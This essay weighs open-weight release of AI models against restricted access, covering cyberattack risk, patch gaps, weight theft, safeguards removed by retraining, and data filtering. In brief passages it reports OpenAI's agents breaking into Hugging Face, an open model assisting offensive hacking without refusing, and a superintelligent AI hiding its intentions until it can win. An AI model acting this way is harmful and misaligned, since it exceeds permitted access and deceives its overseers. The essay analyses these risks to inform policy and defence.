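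Past attacks did serious damage, but people recovered from them. On December 23, 2015, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had been inside the power companies' networks for months. Staff restored the power within about six hours, partly by going to the substations and working the switches by hand. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya crippled the shipping company Maersk, which then reinstalled some 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. A company can restore damaged computers from backups and disconnect the working ones to protect them in the meantime.

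Alexander relied on this difference in his 2026 essay. He expected criminals with open-weight models to cause billions of dollars in damage, after which companies would face lawsuits and the government would step in. He thought it implausible that everyone would be hacked constantly until the internet collapsed, because the government would act long before then. The warning he hoped for is more likely with cyberattacks than with bioterrorism, since people attack computers every day and victims usually notice when their files disappear. However, a ban at that stage wouldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded, so defense would still depend mostly on patches and backups.

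The limit on damage depends on the target and the timing. If an attack on a power grid destroys large transformers, engineers may need more than a year to replace them, and data backups won't help. If a hospital loses its computers for a week, it can recover its records, but patients may die in the meantime. Attackers can also break into many organizations quietly and act against all of them at once, as a government might at the start of a war. Maersk could hire outside help because most other companies still had working computers. The Ukrainian engineers could use manual switches because their grid still had them, but some newer grids have fewer.

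### The transition

AI may well favor defenders in the end, even if programs never run out of flaws. Suppose programmers add ten flaws a month to a large program, and each lasts 30 months on average before somebody finds and fixes it. About 300 flaws are unfixed at any time. If AI shortens the average to one month, only about ten are unfixed. Even if programmers also use AI to write ten times as much code of the same quality, about 100 flaws are unfixed, a third of the original 300.

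The transition is dangerous because the 300 old flaws are still in the program when AI good enough to find them arrives. Defenders may find most of them within a few weeks, but they then have to write, test and install hundreds of patches at once, for this program and every other. Attackers with the same AI can find the same flaws and start using them immediately. So although the AI favors defense in the long run, for a while it gives attackers more usable flaws than they have ever had.

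The harm a powerful hacking AI does depends on who gets it first. If only one criminal had it, he could easily break into most networks, and nobody else could find the flaws he was using. If the main software companies had it too, they could repair the programs most people use, and a few months' head start would let them clear much of the backlog of flaws. Once everyone had it, small organizations could also check their own systems, but more people could attack those that hadn't done so.

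The many-AIs reply is therefore plausible for software that its makers can update, provided that companies patch in days instead of months. The founders mistakenly treated it as true of AI in general. AI will speed up the discovery and repair of flaws long before hospitals and power companies have replaced all their old equipment. Even with a better AI, a hospital can't install a patch that nobody wrote for its 2015 scanner, and it may not have the money for a new scanner.

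## What restricting access would change

Someone who wants to start an epidemic doesn't need an open-weight model if he can steal a closed one, trick one into helping him, or work for a government that has built its own. Restricting access to an AI therefore reduces the risk of an offense-dominant harm but doesn't eliminate it. How much the restriction helps depends on how many attackers it stops and what defenders do with the extra time.

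### What restriction buys

Suppose, as in the worse of the two pathogen cases, that open-sourcing an AI would lead to five capable attempts at an epidemic every year. If the AI ran only on its developer's computers, and the developer's safeguards stopped nine out of ten of these attempts, there would be one every two years. That is still far too many for something that can kill millions, but every other defense would have only a tenth as many attempts to stop.

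A developer that hosts its own model can also change its mind. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* listed what a developer permanently gives up by releasing the weights: the ability to watch for misuse, improve the safeguards when people find holes in them, choose who gets access, and withdraw the model. Suppose researchers discover six months after a release that a model helps novices much more than anyone thought. If the company hosts the model, it can withdraw it then, limiting the exposure to six months. If people have downloaded the weights, they can keep using the model, and after five years they will have had ten times as long to misuse it.

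If only one company restricts access, the main effect is a delay, because another developer may release something similar a few months later. At five attempts a year, a four-month delay prevents one or two attempts and a seven-month delay prevents about three. If every developer restricted access, the delay would last until someone new could afford to build the same thing.

### What restriction leaves

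Musk worried in 2016 that a dictator or an intelligence agency would steal a closely held AI. A trained model is a computer file, so a thief can copy it. If five companies each have a 5 percent chance of losing their best model in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 23 percent. A stolen model is usually less dangerous than a published one because a spy agency has good reason to keep it to itself, but a criminal might sell it to anyone.

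Governments can train their own models, and limits on what companies publish do little to stop them. The Soviet bomb suggests that even good secrecy may not hold back a determined state for long. But a state is easier to deter than an unknown individual.

Customers may trick a closed model into helping them, and its developer may lose control of it. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, when no outsider had the agents' weights. That month, a group of technology companies argued in an open letter, which OpenAI later signed, that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

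The founders most feared abuse by the few people who control the AI, and restricting access makes this danger worse. Selling access to a hosted model helps, because millions of people can use an AI that only one company owns. Sutskever drew a similar distinction in his 2016 email between sharing the benefits of AI and sharing the science. But customers have access only as long as the company allows it, and the company can reserve a stronger version for itself. Alexander, who had argued against open AI in 2015, wrote in his 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten that open weights might make the difference between living as "free yeomen" and living as "corporate serfs".

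### The middle positions of 2016

Some people in 2016 looked for a position between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In her August post, Krakovna separated technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as a laboratory's goals, its forecasts and the members of its ethics board. She thought laboratories should generally be open about strategy and decide case by case whether to publish technical information.

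She considered papers and data safer to share than code, because researchers need them more and it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper. She also proposed that developers publish the objective function, which defines the system's goal, but withhold the optimization code that makes the system good at achieving it. The public could then check whether the goal reflected society's values without being able to run the AI.

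This division doesn't fit the AI of 2026 very well. A language model's behavior depends heavily on what it learned in training, so the public would learn less from the objective function than Krakovna hoped. Her list also left out the trained weights, which are now the most dangerous thing to release. Her general method has lasted better than the details, since a company can still publish its test results and safety plans without publishing its model. She admitted that verifying what a company was sharing would be difficult, but thought the leading companies should still agree on joint guidelines.

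In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom considered a compromise in which a project starts open and closes later. If advanced AI was still far off, he wrote, other researchers would probably learn current results before they mattered anyway, so openness would do little harm. OpenAI privately had essentially the same plan.

One of the main reasons to favor openness was to prevent a small group from keeping the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Bostrom wrote that reversible openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share those benefits, since a laboratory can close whenever it likes. Releasing a model's weights is a much more believable promise, but also a dangerous one, because nobody can take them back.

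A believable promise to share the gains from AI would be valuable. Bostrom thought developers would have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed if they expected to share in the benefits even when a rival won. He suggested several ways to encourage this without publishing code, including owning stock in one another's companies, joint research ventures and a neutral third party to monitor everyone's progress. These measures would not have given everyone an AI, but they address the fear of a monopoly fairly directly.

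Bostrom objected to openness mainly because it takes away a leader's chance to pause. In his example, a team finishes an AI but needs six more months to design, build and test a way to control it. If many competitors are nearly as advanced, the team that does this work may lose its lead to one that doesn't. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Restricting access can preserve the leader's margin over people who depend on published work, but not over a closed rival that is only a month behind.

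### When publishing helps defenders

The case for openness is strong in computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and the public later. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether the same practice suits AI. They were responding to a debate that began in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that could generate plausible text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI and its critics borrowed ideas from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version of the model, partly to show that withholding it was futile.

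Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. They called this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and where it falls depends on what researchers publish. A new idea helps experts who had nearly reached it. Code helps less skilled people, who couldn't have written it from the paper, and trained weights help people who couldn't have paid for the training.

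Publishing information about a danger helps defenders when they wouldn't otherwise have learned of it, and when a good remedy exists and is easy to spread. Software flaws often meet these conditions, because patches are usually quick to write and deliver. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. The case for publishing is weaker still in nuclear engineering, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

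They thought AI was often more like the locks than the software, because it can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and obtain money by telephone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software might detect the imitation, but using it could mean monitoring everyone's calls and interrupting many honest ones. Phone companies will therefore find it harder to protect their customers from this fraud than their access to AI alone would suggest.

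Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication does less for security in AI than in software. The rules for publishing software flaws don't clearly apply even to AI used for hacking, arguably its most obvious misuse by 2026. Programmers know exactly what to repair when a flaw is published, but when a model that can find flaws is published, they still have to search for them, and attackers can start the same search that day.

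They also rejected the excuse that somebody else will publish soon anyway. They wrote that a researcher should ask which decision she would want the whole field to make. Otherwise each laboratory can truthfully say that its own release changes little, even though the effects compound. For example, if ten releases each make attackers 10 percent more effective, attackers end up about 2.6 times as effective.

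### Computing power

Alexander changed his mind about part of his 2015 objection. He explained in his 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten that he and other critics hadn't known about computing power, training or scaling, and had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak. Anyone who had the algorithms could then have been "their own frontier lab". Instead, he wrote, people who download an open-weight model can use it but can't improve on it.

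People who download a model can retrain it for particular tasks, as Alexander says when he discusses hacking, but they can't turn it into the next, much stronger model without a very expensive data center. This considerably weakens his accident argument, in which the careless Dr. Amoral downloads Dr. Good's findings and finishes first. Dr. Amoral would now also need billions of dollars' worth of chips. Hibbard predicted in 2016 that only a few institutions would have enough computing power to build the first human-level AI, and on this he was closer to the truth than Alexander.

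The need for computing power does much less to stop misuse. Training is the expensive part, and a company that releases the weights has already paid for it. Running the model is cheaper, and the hardware needed for a given level of performance becomes easier to obtain over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of what was the best AI within the previous year.

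Open releases may also end without a ban because of their expense. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) argues that large open models almost certainly don't pay for themselves and exist because of overinvestment, prestige, lax regulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic's lead over everyone else. If a Chinese laboratory overtook the American companies, it might well stop releasing its weights. Models that people have already downloaded would remain in use.

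### How long the delay lasts

The best models in 2026 are closed, and comparable open-weight ones follow some months later. In May, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated from an index combining many tests that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. It had earlier put the average at three months.

In AISI's separate tests of hacking skill, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI estimated in May that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks between a third and a little over half as long.

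These measurements disagree on whether open models are catching up. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a different set of tests in October 2026 and found that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest American models. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't train their models to pass, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

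Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes tests in which a company called Vals found a much smaller difference. In simulated break-ins, a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81 percent of its objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73 percent. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the models had to move from one company's network into another's. There, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, so attackers who can tolerate many failed attempts may do better with the cheaper model.

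### What defenders did with the time

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI deliberately gave some defenders a head start. In April, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos Preview to large companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI's Daybreak program gave vetted security researchers access to models with fewer restrictions, and in November OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers.

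There is some evidence that this worked. A post reproduced by Mediafax describes a paper that compared 13 Glasswing companies with 267 Chinese technology companies, which could not join. The 13 disclosed about 120 percent more flaws than the comparison suggested they would have otherwise. The estimated increase was only about 40 percent when the comparison group was 26 large companies from outside China. Anthropic also chose the participants, and they may have been better prepared to use the model. The number of disclosed flaws is also weak evidence of how many computers received the repairs.

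If owners patch half of the remaining exposed machines every 30 days, 6 percent are still exposed after four months and less than 1 percent after seven. If defenders spend the first two months finding flaws and writing patches, those figures rise to 25 percent and 3 percent. A delay of a few months can be enough for browsers and online services, but it won't protect machines that nobody can patch, however long it lasts.

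The head start can also end early, because attackers can work out a flaw from its published repair. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reported that for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. A model that is half a year behind at finding flaws may therefore be only days behind at using them. Software makers can respond by delivering fixes sooner after writing them, without restricting anyone's AI.

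*php2shell*, by the security company Hacktron, describes a contrasting case. A researcher in the Daybreak program found critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, and helped its maintainers patch them. Hacktron then gave several AI models a working attack to adapt to a new target. Two closed models succeeded within about six hours. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, failed after more than 20 hours, and two other open-weight models did worse. By late October, Hacktron had found no convincing public evidence of large-scale attacks, although many websites remained unpatched. Hacktron tested only one target and sells security services, but the result suggests that closed models' lead of a few months can matter even after a patch is public.

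The repairs were a burden. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes "Black October", a wave of critical disclosures that strained emergency security teams. He thought the strain suggested that the system was working. Smaller organizations without such teams may have experienced Black October differently.

A delay of months helps much less against a new disease, because an attacker may not release it until long after the delay has ended, even though the 100-day target for a new vaccine seems to fit within the delay. Vaccine makers can still use the time to prepare factories and trials, and companies that screen DNA orders can improve their software. AISI measured only cyber skills, so its estimate can't be used to work out how long biologists have.

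### Safeguards that survive release

Restricting access would matter less if developers could make an open-weight model safe before releasing it. Developers usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. British and American government testers later examined Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with offensive cyber operations without refusing.

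A developer can instead assume that the safeguards will fail and measure how dangerous the model is without them. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues describe retraining the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI considered below its threshold for high risk. In biology, it did only slightly better than existing open-weight models.

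This test was sensible and much more informative than checking whether the model refused harmful requests. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and outsiders may later find better ways to retrain it. OpenAI also based part of its reassurance on comparing gpt-oss with models that others had released, which is the reasoning Shevlane and Dafoe warned against.

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, also from August 2025, by removing text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data of fairly small models (about seven billion parameters). The models did about as well as others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted extensive retraining on the missing material far better than models given safeguards after training.

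The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search engine. Filtering therefore makes attackers do more of the work themselves, which is useful when lack of skill is their main obstacle. It is less clear that filtering would work for much larger models, which may be able to infer what was removed. It would probably work worse for hacking, because writing and repairing programs well requires most of the knowledge needed to break into them.

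### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander now describes himself as neutral about open-weight models. He doubts that they can last, but would rather wait than ban them in advance. He draws on the responses to the September 11 attacks, Covid-19 and the Hugging Face incident to argue that people generally hate preparing for a disaster but will do almost anything after the first small one. He therefore recommends early action only where a first small disaster would come too late to help.

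He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI is such a case, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He puts criminal misuse in the other category, but he concedes that AI might improve too fast for a minor biological attack to come before a major one.

A ban can't recall copies people have already downloaded, so waiting to impose one works only if the models released by then are too weak for mass murder. He may be right that they will be, because the best open-weight models trail the closed ones and governments can watch what the closed ones do. He puts the lag at about six months and says that closed AIs, if their makers had learned to control them, would have that long to warn people and prepare. In his 2015 essay, he expected Dr. Good to lose this head start, but computing power has restored part of it.

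### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against relying on restriction at all. They called it nonproliferation, after the treaty on nuclear weapons, and preferred *resilience*, making society better able to withstand harm whoever has the AI. As training gets cheaper, more people can build a model of any given strength, so a government that wants to stop them has to monitor more and more of the population. Restriction also leaves everyone dependent on a few companies, whose failures affect everyone at once.

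They also thought that a model is often a poor place to stop misuse, because it has too little information about the situation. A request to write a persuasive email looks much the same from a salesman as from a swindler. An email provider can see that one sender has written to a million strangers, and a browser can block the fake website the message links to. These defenses work whether the swindler uses a closed model, a stolen model or no model at all.

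Defenders can use open models too, which is the best reply to the 2015 objection for harms that people can survive and learn from. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive said that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article answered that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Both claims are plausible, because Hugging Face employs AI engineers and most hospitals don't.

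Resilience also has to exist before the attack, and if Alexander is right about politics, governments won't pay for much of it until something goes wrong. Restriction is easier to start quickly, since a company can decline to publish. Restriction can also give governments time to build resilience, which can make restriction less necessary later. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weakest for a contagious engineered disease, because governments haven't finished building the defenses that might make open release tolerable.
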